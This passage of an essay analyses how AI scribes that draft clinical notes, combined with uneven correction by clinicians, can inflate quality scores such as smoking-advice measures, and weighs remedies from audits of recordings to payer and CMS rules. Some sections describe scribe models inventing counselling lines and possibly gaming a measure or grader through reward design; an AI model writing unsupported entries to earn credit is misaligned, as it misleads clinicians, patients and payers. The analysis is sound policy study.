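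No known study has measured whether clinicians' edits, on balance, add or remove statements that satisfy a quality measure. Zhou and colleagues plan to study which kinds of content clinicians add and delete. Without recordings of the visits, that would still leave part of the question open, because a researcher comparing a draft with a signed note cannot tell whether added advice was given during the visit or invented.

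### How uneven correction tilts a score

A score can rise even if no clinician cares about it. In an invented example, doctors see 1,000 smokers and advise 600 to quit. The scribe wrongly records advice in 60 drafts and omits real advice from another 60. These errors cancel, so the drafts would give the correct score of 60%. The doctors then delete half the false entries and restore 80% of the missing ones, which raises the score to 61.8%.

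| | Drafts | Signed notes |
|---|---|---|
| Advice wrongly recorded | 60 | 30 |
| Advice wrongly omitted | 60 | 12 |
| Notes with either error | 120 | 42 |
| **Score** | **60.0%** | **61.8%** |

The doctors removed almost two-thirds of the errors and made the score less accurate. The signed notes overstate care whenever:

**false entries in drafts × share not deleted > omissions in drafts × share not restored**

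In this example, the lean reverses if the doctors restore fewer than half of the omissions, or if they still restore 80% but the drafts omit the advice given to more than 150 patients.

*For the record*, a review of scribes in dentistry and wider healthcare, suggests that omissions may be especially hard to spot because the reader has to recognise what is absent. A small experiment in Seoul fits this. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues (2025) had six emergency doctors write 50 discharge notes by hand and then edit AI drafts of the same notes. The model worked from patients' records, not from conversations. One draft recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied, and five of the six doctors removed them. Six drafts left something out. The doctors had left out the same item in 21 of their 36 handwritten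 versions of those notes, and they are unlikely to restore a fact that they would not have written down themselves.

If doctors treated smoking advice this way, they would delete five-sixths of the false entries and restore about 42% of the missing ones. The signed notes in the example would then contain 10 false entries and 35 omissions, and the score would fall to 57.5%. A single invented splint is very little evidence, but it shows how easily the tendency could be reversed.

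Care-gap alerts can push it back up. An alert appears when advice is missing from the record, but not when an entry is false. A doctor who only wants to clear her screen may therefore restore most omissions and overlook half of the false entries. In that case, the pressure comes from whoever decided that the software should check only for missing entries.

### Motive, fatigue and trust

Bonuses, dashboards and reminders give some clinicians a reason to keep a false line in a drafted note. British doctors changed what they recorded when quality payments changed. They had to make the entries themselves, whereas a doctor with an AI scribe can gain false credit by leaving the draft uncorrected. Selectively keeping errors that earn credit is therefore easier, and much harder to distinguish from carelessness.

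*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) reports on a two-month pilot with 31 volunteer physicians at the University of California, Davis. The vendor supplied editing figures for 960 notes. Physicians left 14.9% of these untouched and changed a median of 9.0% of the words. Averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

Medical Economics (2026) links the untouched notes to the temptation to stop checking a tool that is nearly always right, but a doctor may also leave a note alone because she has read it and found it correct. The physicians gave full marks for quality to 68% of a separate sample of 356 drafts, so the share of notes left untouched was, if anything, smaller than the share that seemed to need no correction.

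The physicians scored each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do, and one example of a 0 was "advice on substance abuse that the clinician did not discuss". Taylor's error totals include only ratings of 1 or higher, so a draft whose only fault was invented advice could have been counted as error-free. The rating is reasonable, since such a line is unlikely to injure anyone. But a doctor who checks drafts for harmful errors will correct a wrong dose and may well leave in the invented counselling that raises a quality score.

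Trust in the draft also affects what clinicians change. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* describes a pilot on 100 hospital admissions. Junior doctors edited a smaller share of the AI-written summaries than of the physician-written ones, yet senior doctors flagged more inaccuracies in the AI drafts. In Seoul, the one doctor who left the splint in was the least experienced of the six. The doctors' edited notes were also closer in wording to the AI draft than to the notes they had written by hand.

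Careful review can still work very well. *For the record* cites a drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people reviewed notes produced by speech recognition. Some errors of this kind are easy to spot. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, cardiologists found that their scribe had turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg*, Dutch for "plant care", and had advised a heart patient to continue chemotherapy. Mistakenly added advice to stop smoking would be harder to notice in a smoker's note.

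Researchers could separate motive from fatigue by checking which false lines survive in signed notes. A doctor who wants a bonus should leave in a false record of smoking advice more often than an equally harmless false record of advice that no quality measure counts. She should also have less reason to keep it once the patient already counts toward the measure for that year. A tired doctor should miss both kinds about equally often, whether or not the patient already counts. No known study has combined drafts, signed notes and recordings to test this. For now, fatigue and trust in the draft are the likelier reasons that false lines survive. When clinicians describe deliberate edits, they are mostly seeking credit for care they say they gave.

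### When edits shape later drafts

A clinician's edits can affect later drafts if a developer trains a model on them. *A Custom-Built Ambient Scribe Reduces Cognitive Load and Documentation Burden* (Morse, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) describes how Included Health, an American telehealth company, tried this with its own scribe. The company trained a small language model on about 130,000 drafts, each paired with the version a clinician had edited and submitted. The model then revised the history section of new drafts. It shortened them by 17%, but it also deleted some mentions of symptoms that patients had said they did not have, which can matter for a diagnosis. The company had not yet tested whether clinicians preferred the result.

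The company measured the quality of its drafts against the notes clinicians submitted, which it treated as "ground truth" because it requires clinicians to review them thoroughly. By that measure, a draft that a doctor signs without reading gets a perfect score. Even expert-written notes are a doubtful standard. In *Objectify, Don't Delete* (Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues, 2026), a study from the scribe company Suki, clinicians checked 40 expert-written notes from a public benchmark against the transcripts. They found invented content in 32 and omissions in all 40.

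Included Health did not keep transcripts of visits, so its model could learn only from the drafts and the edited text. The invented example of uneven correction shows how this could introduce errors. Doctors delete smoking advice from 30 of the 600 drafts that contain it (5%) and add it to 48 of the 400 that lack it (12%). A model that copied those rates with no record of which patients had been advised would raise the number of false entries from 60 to about 98, because most of the patients whose drafts lack the line were never advised. The effect would probably be smaller with a real model, which would have clues from the rest of the note and might learn to leave the line alone. Included Health's model also mainly removed text rather than adding it.

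Training on edits would also give some clinicians far more influence than others. One physician in the Davis pilot produced 809 of the 7,545 notes, while another produced 10. Written feedback is even more uneven. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found comments on only 0.93% of 50,123 visits at UCSF. Of 470 physicians, 415 left none, and one left 151 of the 467 comments. One category of complaints, about sleep medicine, seems to come from a single specialist. Physicians may also correct an error without reporting it, and they have little reason to report one that does no harm.

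Edits can also feed into prompts. Guo and colleagues recommend reusable templates for each clinician and "controlled learning from prior edits". If a clinic shared one doctor's template, the line on counselling she likes to include would also appear in her colleagues' drafts, and they might not know where it came from.

Vendors disclose some of this. Gupta and colleagues explain how Suki used a year of feedback, with 10,801 rated notes and 3,496 comments, to write criteria for AI models that check its notes for unsupported statements and missing facts. The models are given the transcript but not the doctor's rating, so they could flag a false statement that the doctor was happy with. Suki has published the criteria but not its prompts or its customers' notes. No vendor is known to have reported how often clinicians add or delete statements about counselling, not even Abridge, which has experimented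 with training on edits. According to The American Bazaar's *The ambient AI scribe illusion* (2026), vendors rarely volunteer even the rate at which clinicians modify notes.

### What the signature settles

According to Fox and colleagues, the usual reassurance about scribes is that a clinician signs every note. On this view, it no longer matters where a line came from once the clinician has signed. In a 2026 KevinMD essay, *The hidden risks of AI documentation tools in clinical practice*, a physician accepts that responsibility for everything in a signed note "belongs to the physician". Abridge, whose software drafts notes, likewise says that the note "ultimately belongs to the clinician", a position that serves its own interests.

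The argument does establish that the doctor vouches for the line, so a coder can rely on it and the doctor can't excuse a false statement by pointing to the software. It is also a reason not to blame the model alone for a higher score, because the doctor could have deleted the line, as five of the six doctors in Seoul did.

But we can't tell from the signature how the line got there. The sixth doctor would probably never have thought to write down a splint that nobody had applied. A doctor may sign a draft because they saw nothing to object to, without having chosen to make each claim in it.

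The signature is also a poor check on brief advice. By evening, a doctor who has seen twenty patients may not remember whether she mentioned smoking to the woman with the bad knee. If the clinic keeps no recording or transcript, she can check the draft only against her memory, which reading the draft may have shaped. Her signature is then much better evidence that she accepted the draft's line about smoking than that she gave the advice.

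## Which remedy follows from which diagnosis

A vendor that thought its model was gaming the smoking measure would try to make its scribe more accurate. Suppose a repair cut false entries from 10% of unadvised smokers back to 2% at the hypothetical clinic, where doctors advise 600 of 1,000 smokers to quit. The score would fall from 61.0% to 57.8%, still keeping 15.0 of the 18.2 points it gained when the clinic adopted the scribe. Anyone who had blamed the whole rise on the model would then wrongly conclude either that the repair had failed or that the remaining rise was better care.

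### What accuracy cannot remove

The remaining 15.0 points come from better capture of advice to quit that doctors did give to 150 smokers. The repaired scribe still misses 30 patients who had advice, so greater accuracy would raise the score further, to 60.0% for a perfect scribe. Lowering the score back to 42.8% by changing the notes would require deleting about 150 true statements.

The insurer needs to change what it compares the score with. If it knows how reliably a clinic records advice, it can work backwards from the score to the care:

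**P(done) = (score − false-entry rate) / (capture rate − false-entry rate)**

The capture rate is the share of advised patients who are counted as advised, and the false-entry rate is the share of unadvised patients who are counted as advised. The corrected figure is the score minus the false-entry rate, divided by the capture rate minus the false-entry rate. For the clinic with its unrepaired scribe, this is (61.0 − 10) / (95 − 10), or 60%. For the neighbouring clinic, which has no scribe and scores 56.4%, it is (56.4 − 2) / (70 − 2), or 80%. The corrected figures rank the clinics correctly, since the neighbouring clinic advises a larger share of its patients despite its lower score.

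The correction is only as accurate as the rates used in it. If the insurer believed that the scribe captured 90% of real advice instead of 95%, it would put the first clinic's care at 64%. A cruder method treats the first year with a scribe as a new starting point and rewards only later changes. This needs no estimate of either rate, but a clinic whose doctors really gave more advice that year would get nothing for it.

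CMS's yearly recalculation of star thresholds can't replace a new baseline, which has to account for how each clinic records care. Suppose scribes add 15 points at half of all plans and the threshold rises by the average, 7.5 points. Plans with scribes then gain 7.5 points relative to the threshold and the rest lose 7.5, although nobody's care has changed.

### Better graders and links to the transcript

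False entries still need fixing, whatever share of the rise in scores they explain. If they come from a badly designed reward, the developer can change the grader, as Ambience did when its model began repeating itself. The Abridge experiments suggest that a grader can seem sound until it is tested on notes chosen to expose its flaws, so a developer worried about invented counselling would need to include examples of it in those tests. But a better grader has no effect on lines that a clinic's template inserts or that a doctor adds to clear an alert.

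A vendor can also link each line of the draft to the part of the transcript that supports it. If the scribe had written "Advised to stop smoking" for the woman with the bad knee, whose daughter keeps telling her to quit, the doctor could click on the line, see the remark about the daughter and delete the line without relying on memory. A line from a template would have no link, which should make it easier to spot.

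Links from the draft to the transcript help only if the doctor follows them and the software has picked the right passage. For example, "Do you still smoke?" supports an entry for smoking screening but not one for advice to quit. Links also don't help with omissions, because a missing line has no link. A vendor could list the transcript passages that no line in the draft uses, but most of any conversation would probably end up on the list.

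### Compulsory review and audits of recordings

Dai and colleagues want health systems to switch off automatic acceptance of drafts and require clinicians to actively review diagnoses and billing elements. This would stop notes from entering the record unread by default, but a tired doctor could still click through the review, and a check designed around diagnoses and billing might miss a line about smoking advice.

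Their other, stronger proposal is to run random audits that compare the audio with the signed note, to catch a drift towards "chart-stuffing". Such an audit can find a false line whether it came from the model, a template or the doctor. The auditor can be fooled only by things people say just to get them into the record, and when the entry concerns advice, the auditor could still check it against the rest of the visit.

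The audit would have to be fairly large. At the hypothetical clinic, 40 of the 610 smokers in the count have false entries, so an auditor who checked 50 counted entries at random would have about a 97% chance of finding at least one. After the repair, only 8 of 578 counted entries are false, but the chance would still be about 50%. A single false entry would therefore be weak evidence of which scribe the clinic has. With 200 entries, the auditor would expect about 13 false ones before the repair and about 3 after it.

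Checking only the entries that earned credit would also miss every omission. To estimate both rates in the formula, an insurer would have to sample from all smokers' visits, including those whose notes don't mention advice.

Recordings may be deleted before anyone calculates the year's quality score. The *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) reports that vendors keep audio for between zero and about 90 days, and transcripts for at least seven days and sometimes indefinitely. Even at 90 days, the recording of a January visit would be gone by May. CHAI also wants vendors to store as little audio as possible, for good privacy reasons. A clinic could reconcile privacy with the need for recordings by choosing a few visits at random after the doctor has signed the notes, and keeping only those recordings, with the patients' consent.

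CHAI recommends that organisations keep other evidence for every visit, including the clinician's sign-off, the model version and the settings in force. An auditor could use this evidence to see whether false lines in the notes began with a new release, which would suggest the vendor was responsible, or with a change of settings at one clinic. Without a record of the conversation, it would show that the doctor signed the note but not whether she gave the advice.

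The rest of the framework would do little to catch false credit. It has no test for inflated quality scores, and its main safety tests concern errors that could harm patients, which are unlikely to include an invented line about smoking advice. Its benchmark for billing is a rise of at least 5.8% in weekly relative value units, the increase that Holmgren and colleagues found at UCSF. CHAI advises organisations to report such gains alongside the quality of notes, but a manager who treated the benchmark as a target would be pursuing an increase that the UCSF researchers could not fully explain.

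### Limits on vendors' features

A health system or regulator could restrict what vendors build, and the most useful restriction would probably be to keep the payer's list of care gaps from the model that drafts the note. The model would then have no information about which lines earn credit. The doctor would still see an alert that a patient was due for smoking advice, and might give it. Banning alerts would lose the real advice they prompt.

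This separation would not stop a doctor from reading the alert and typing the line herself. It would also make some accurate notes less useful to coders, because the scribe would no longer be given the terms they need. A model trained on old notes could still write lines that payers like without being given a list.

Dai and colleagues suggest that policymakers and large health systems certify tools that meet standards for documentation quality, and require disclosure of which text an AI drafted. But federal policy on health software is moving towards fewer requirements. In October 2026, ONC, the federal office that certifies such software, published *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, a final rule that removes and revises certification criteria to reduce the burden on developers. The criteria it covers include those for decision support and for the automatic calculation of measures,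 so a new federal limit on care-gap features looks unlikely for now.

Buyers can act sooner. Dai and colleagues advise them to judge vendors by clinical and operational results instead of higher billing levels or more diagnoses. They also recommend contracts that return money to the health system if insurers respond to higher billing by cutting their rates. Such a term would give vendors less reason to pursue revenue that insurers will take back. It would not limit false credit on quality measures, because an insurer that shares in the bonus has little reason to reclaim it.

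### Changing the bonus

If a clinic keeps false entries because they bring in money, the obvious remedy is to stop paying for them. Britain's experience suggests that this would greatly change the records where staff make the entries themselves. But if nobody changed the AI scribe, the hypothetical clinic could still have 40 false entries, and its managers would have even less reason to look for them.

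Ending a bonus can also reduce care, as Morales and colleagues thought had probably happened in Scotland. Brief advice to stop smoking is worth encouraging, so an insurer could instead drop the thresholds and pay a small amount for each point of improvement. A large sum would then no longer depend on a few extra patients. This would reduce the pressure near a threshold but put a little more on everyone else.

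For most clinicians in MIPS, the federal program that adjusts clinicians' Medicare payments, the adjustments are already small. HFMA's *Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule for 2027* (2026) reports CMS's projection that about 87% of clinicians would receive an increase, with a median of 0.83%, and about 8% a cut, with a median of 2.62%. On $100,000 of Medicare billing, the median increase would be $830 and the median cut $2,620. Shrinking these adjustments further would do little to reduce false credit at most practices. A practice that expects to fall just below the passing score of 75 has more reason to search its notes for extra points.

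CMS has recently made some easy measures more valuable. A measure is "topped out" when nearly everyone does well on it, and until now a clinician could earn at most 7 of 10 points for one that had been topped out for two years or more. According to MDinteractive, starting in 2027 CMS will lift that cap for any of the 77 designated "core" measures it affects, so a near-perfect score can earn all 10 points. Scribes could raise scores on many documentation-based measures to nearly 100%, and the cap would have limited the reward for those scores.

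### When payers cut back

One of insurers' own billing remedies is to downcode high-level visit claims automatically, as Cigna began doing in October 2025. Dai and colleagues cite similar reviews at Aetna Better Health of Kentucky. Such rules can save money, but they compare the claim with the note, so a claim will pass if the note overstates the visit to match. In the VA study that used actors with hidden recorders, an insurer that read only the notes would have accepted 17 more visits at the second-highest level than the recordings justified.

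Automatic downcoding is most likely to hurt a doctor who handled a difficult case and wrote three lines about it. Her employer can protect her next claim by buying a scribe that writes more, so downcoding may speed up the change insurers adopted it to resist. Dai and colleagues ask regulators to make the criteria public and open to appeal, and to aim audits at unjustified claims "without penalizing completeness". Appeals would help the doctor with the short note, though they would also take up her time.

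In Medicare Advantage, CMS cuts all risk scores by the same percentage to offset more intensive coding. This is a reasonable response to more complete recording of diagnoses. If every plan's patients look 10% sicker only because doctors now record more of their illnesses, Medicare should not pay 10% more for them. A uniform cut of about 9% resets the baseline and restores the old total.

A uniform percentage cut is a poor response to false diagnoses, because it takes the same share from a plan that invents illnesses as from one that records them honestly. It also hurts plans and practices whose records have not changed. Dai and colleagues warn that clinics serving poorer patients may adopt scribes late and be especially exposed if many of their patients are in Medicare Advantage. Recalibrating the risk model so that the payment for each diagnosis is closer to what patients with that diagnosis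 now cost would correct the general level of payment but not the difference between clinics.

None of these cuts affects the smoking score. To treat quality measures the same way, a payer would have to deduct points for fuller recording, and it would have the same trouble telling honest clinics from the rest.

### Asking the patient

Payers could also choose measures that a clinic's software has less power to change. NCQA has just done the opposite for smoking by replacing a measure based on a survey (CAHPS, according to Cotiviti's *NCQA releases proposed HEDIS MY 2026 updates*) with one based on records. In August 2025 NCQA confirmed the change for 2026.

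NCQA had good reasons to replace the survey with a record-based measure. It wanted to fill the gaps in the survey and reduce the burden of reporting, and a record-based measure can cover every patient rather than only a sample. But the survey was NCQA's only source outside the clinic for evidence on smoking advice, and NCQA gave it up just as software began to write more of the clinic's records.

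Comparisons with taped consultations showed that patients' memories are not very accurate either. Surveys are therefore a poor measure of how much advice doctors give, but they can still be good at detecting changes in the amount, because a new scribe at the clinic should not alter how well patients remember. In England, comparing the records with patients' answers revealed that recorded advice had grown faster than remembered advice.

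A plan could keep a small survey for this purpose. If it asked 400 smokers each year and about 60% reported receiving advice, the year-to-year change would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. The survey could therefore distinguish a real rise of 18 points from no rise. It would not detect the 3.2 points of extra false credit and would be too expensive to repeat at every clinic.

NCQA could also use the records it already collects to publish separate rates for counselling and medication. Its new rate gives credit for either one. If counselling jumped and medication did not change, plans would have reason to check the notes, since prescriptions leave evidence at the pharmacy. Some doctors might respond to separate rates by prescribing to patients who would rather quit without a drug, so the medication rate would work better as a check than as a target.

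The most important outcome is how many patients quit smoking, which an AI-drafted sentence in a note cannot change. But a single clinic would struggle to detect a change in that number. If advice led two more smokers in every 100 to quit, a clinic that advised 100 more smokers would see only two more quit, a difference that chance could easily hide. Where an outcome measure adjusts for recorded illness, fuller notes alone can still improve the result.

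CMS's 2027 rule adds five measures of physical function based on patients' own answers, which replace seven older measures, and a measure of patients' experience of anaesthesia. But MDinteractive also reports that CMS removed a patient-reported measure of primary care because too few clinicians used it for CMS to set a benchmark. CMS also ended the requirement to report at least one outcome measure, or a high-priority measure if no outcome measure applied. Clinicians outside small practices must report a core measure instead, so many of them could now choose six measures that include no outcome measure.

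The wider trend is towards measuring quality from clinical records. An NCQA representative told a 2026 conference that quality measures should "flow out of clinical data", according to RISE, which held the event. Clinical data are more detailed than insurance claims, but an AI scribe may have drafted part of them.

### Medicare's credit for using AI

The same Medicare rule, which CMS finalised on 4 November 2026, will reward clinicians for overseeing AI. MDinteractive lists "Clinician Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Improve Patient Care" among six new improvement activities for 2027. Improvement activities make up 15% of a clinician's MIPS score, according to HFMA. An earlier activity, "Patient Safety in Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)", took effect in 2026, according to CMS's *2026 PFS Final Rule QCDR and Qualified Registries Fact Sheet*.

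HCC Buddy's *CMS proposes a MIPS activity for AI governance* (2026), an article for medical coders, quotes the activity description CMS proposed in July. Clinicians would earn credit by setting policies to evaluate and monitor AI tools, or by helping to develop such tools. The examples include "AI-generated notes with clinician review" and using AI to identify care gaps. CMS did not say in the description what a policy must contain or who should do the monitoring.

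The credit could encourage useful checks. HCC Buddy suggests that practices sample AI-drafted notes and log what they send back for correction, and a practice could extend the log to comparisons with recordings. But a practice could instead write a policy requiring a signature on every draft and never find out whether the drafts are accurate. The credit would then have the same weakness as the old hospital measure for smoking advice.

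HCC Buddy expects coders to find many of the errors, and its checklist covers dropped negations, old conditions the tool carried forward, and statements the clinician never made. A coder who has only the note can spot a contradiction between two sections, but she can't tell that a plausible line in a smoker's note records smoking advice the clinician never gave.

### Guidance on AI that reads the notes

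The National Quality Forum's draft report *Quality Measures Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) Methods* (2025) covers a later step, using AI to calculate the score. According to 24x7, the report's recommendations range from a measure's development to long-term monitoring, and address the organisations being measured as well as those that design measures and run the programmes.

An extraction tool can be accurate and still pass on a scribe's mistake. If the signed note records that the doctor advised the patient to quit, the tool should report that advice. Comparing its output with the note would reveal no error, and the tool might increase false credit by finding lines that human coders used to miss. Guidance on these measures would need to cover how the notes were written, and the most direct test would again be to check notes against a sample of recordings.

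The consultation on the draft raised the question of when an organisation should have to monitor a measure that uses AI. Covered California (2025), California's health insurance marketplace, welcomed the guidance but did not answer this question. The forum planned to publish a final version in spring 2026, according to AuntMinnie's *NQF seeks comments on 'high stakes' healthcare quality measurement*. No final version is known to have appeared.

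### When the institution gets all the blame

Treating the whole problem as one of incentives would be just as much of a mistake. If the insurer only ended the hypothetical clinic's bonus, the 40 smokers with false entries would still have them, and their next doctor might assume that a colleague had already raised the subject. Changing a quality measure also would not correct scribe errors that earn no bonus and do more harm, such as recording a treatment that the clinician had withdrawn.

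Blaming institutions alone also suits vendors. A company that rewarded its model for complete notes, or told it to fill every heading, could blame the payment system and leave the model unchanged. One clinic's bonus doesn't affect that design, so the scribe would keep making the same errors at every other clinic that uses it. The vendor is often the only party that can change the weights and may be the only one that can see the full prompt. If its design produced the false lines, it should have to fix them even if customers were happy with the scores.

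The payment system can still be the larger problem. At the hypothetical clinic, better capture accounts for more than four-fifths of the rise, and the insurer is wrong to pay a bonus for it as if it were better care. The insurer's mistake does not reduce the vendor's share of the problem.

### Acting at several points

The remedies work on different parts of the problem, which is a good reason to combine them, but they can also interfere with one another. The table shows what would happen at the hypothetical clinic if its doctors kept advising 600 smokers throughout. The insurer's deduction adjusts for fuller recording. The clinic scored 42.8% before it had a scribe.

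| What changes | Score after any deduction | Smokers with false entries |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.0% | 40 |
| Vendor repairs the scribe | 57.8% | 8 |
| Insurer deducts 18.2 points | 42.8% | 40 |
| Vendor repairs the scribe, insurer still deducts 18.2 points | 39.6% | 8 |
| Vendor repairs the scribe, insurer deducts 15.0 points | 42.8% | 8 |

A deduction alone makes the score look right but leaves every false entry in place. If the insurer keeps the full deduction after the repair, the clinic ends up 3.2 points below its old score because it accepted a more accurate scribe, and its managers would have been better off refusing the update. The insurer therefore needs a new audit to re-estimate the deduction whenever the scribe changes.

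If each visit took 15 minutes to check, an audit of 200 visits would take 50 hours and cost $2,000 at an assumed $40 an hour. A practice that billed Medicare $250,000 and received the median MIPS increase would gain about $2,075, so the audit would use up nearly all of the gain. A small practice could not absorb this cost as easily as a large health system could.

Whether clinics could share the cost of an audit depends on where the false entries come from. If the model produces them, 200 visits drawn from 50 clinics would give a fair estimate for all 50, and the vendor could reasonably pay. If one clinic's template or prompt produces them, the same audit would include about four visits from that clinic and would probably miss the problem. Shared audits are therefore good for checking a vendor's release, but a clinic that writes its own prompts needs its own audit.

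Review also takes doctors' time. If a doctor saw 20 patients in an eight-hour session and spent an extra 30 seconds on each note following links to the transcript, she would lose 10 of the 13 to 16 minutes that scribes saved in the study of five health systems. Review would take less time if doctors had to check only the lines that earn credit and have no other evidence, such as counselling, and laboratory and pharmacy data were used to verify the rest.
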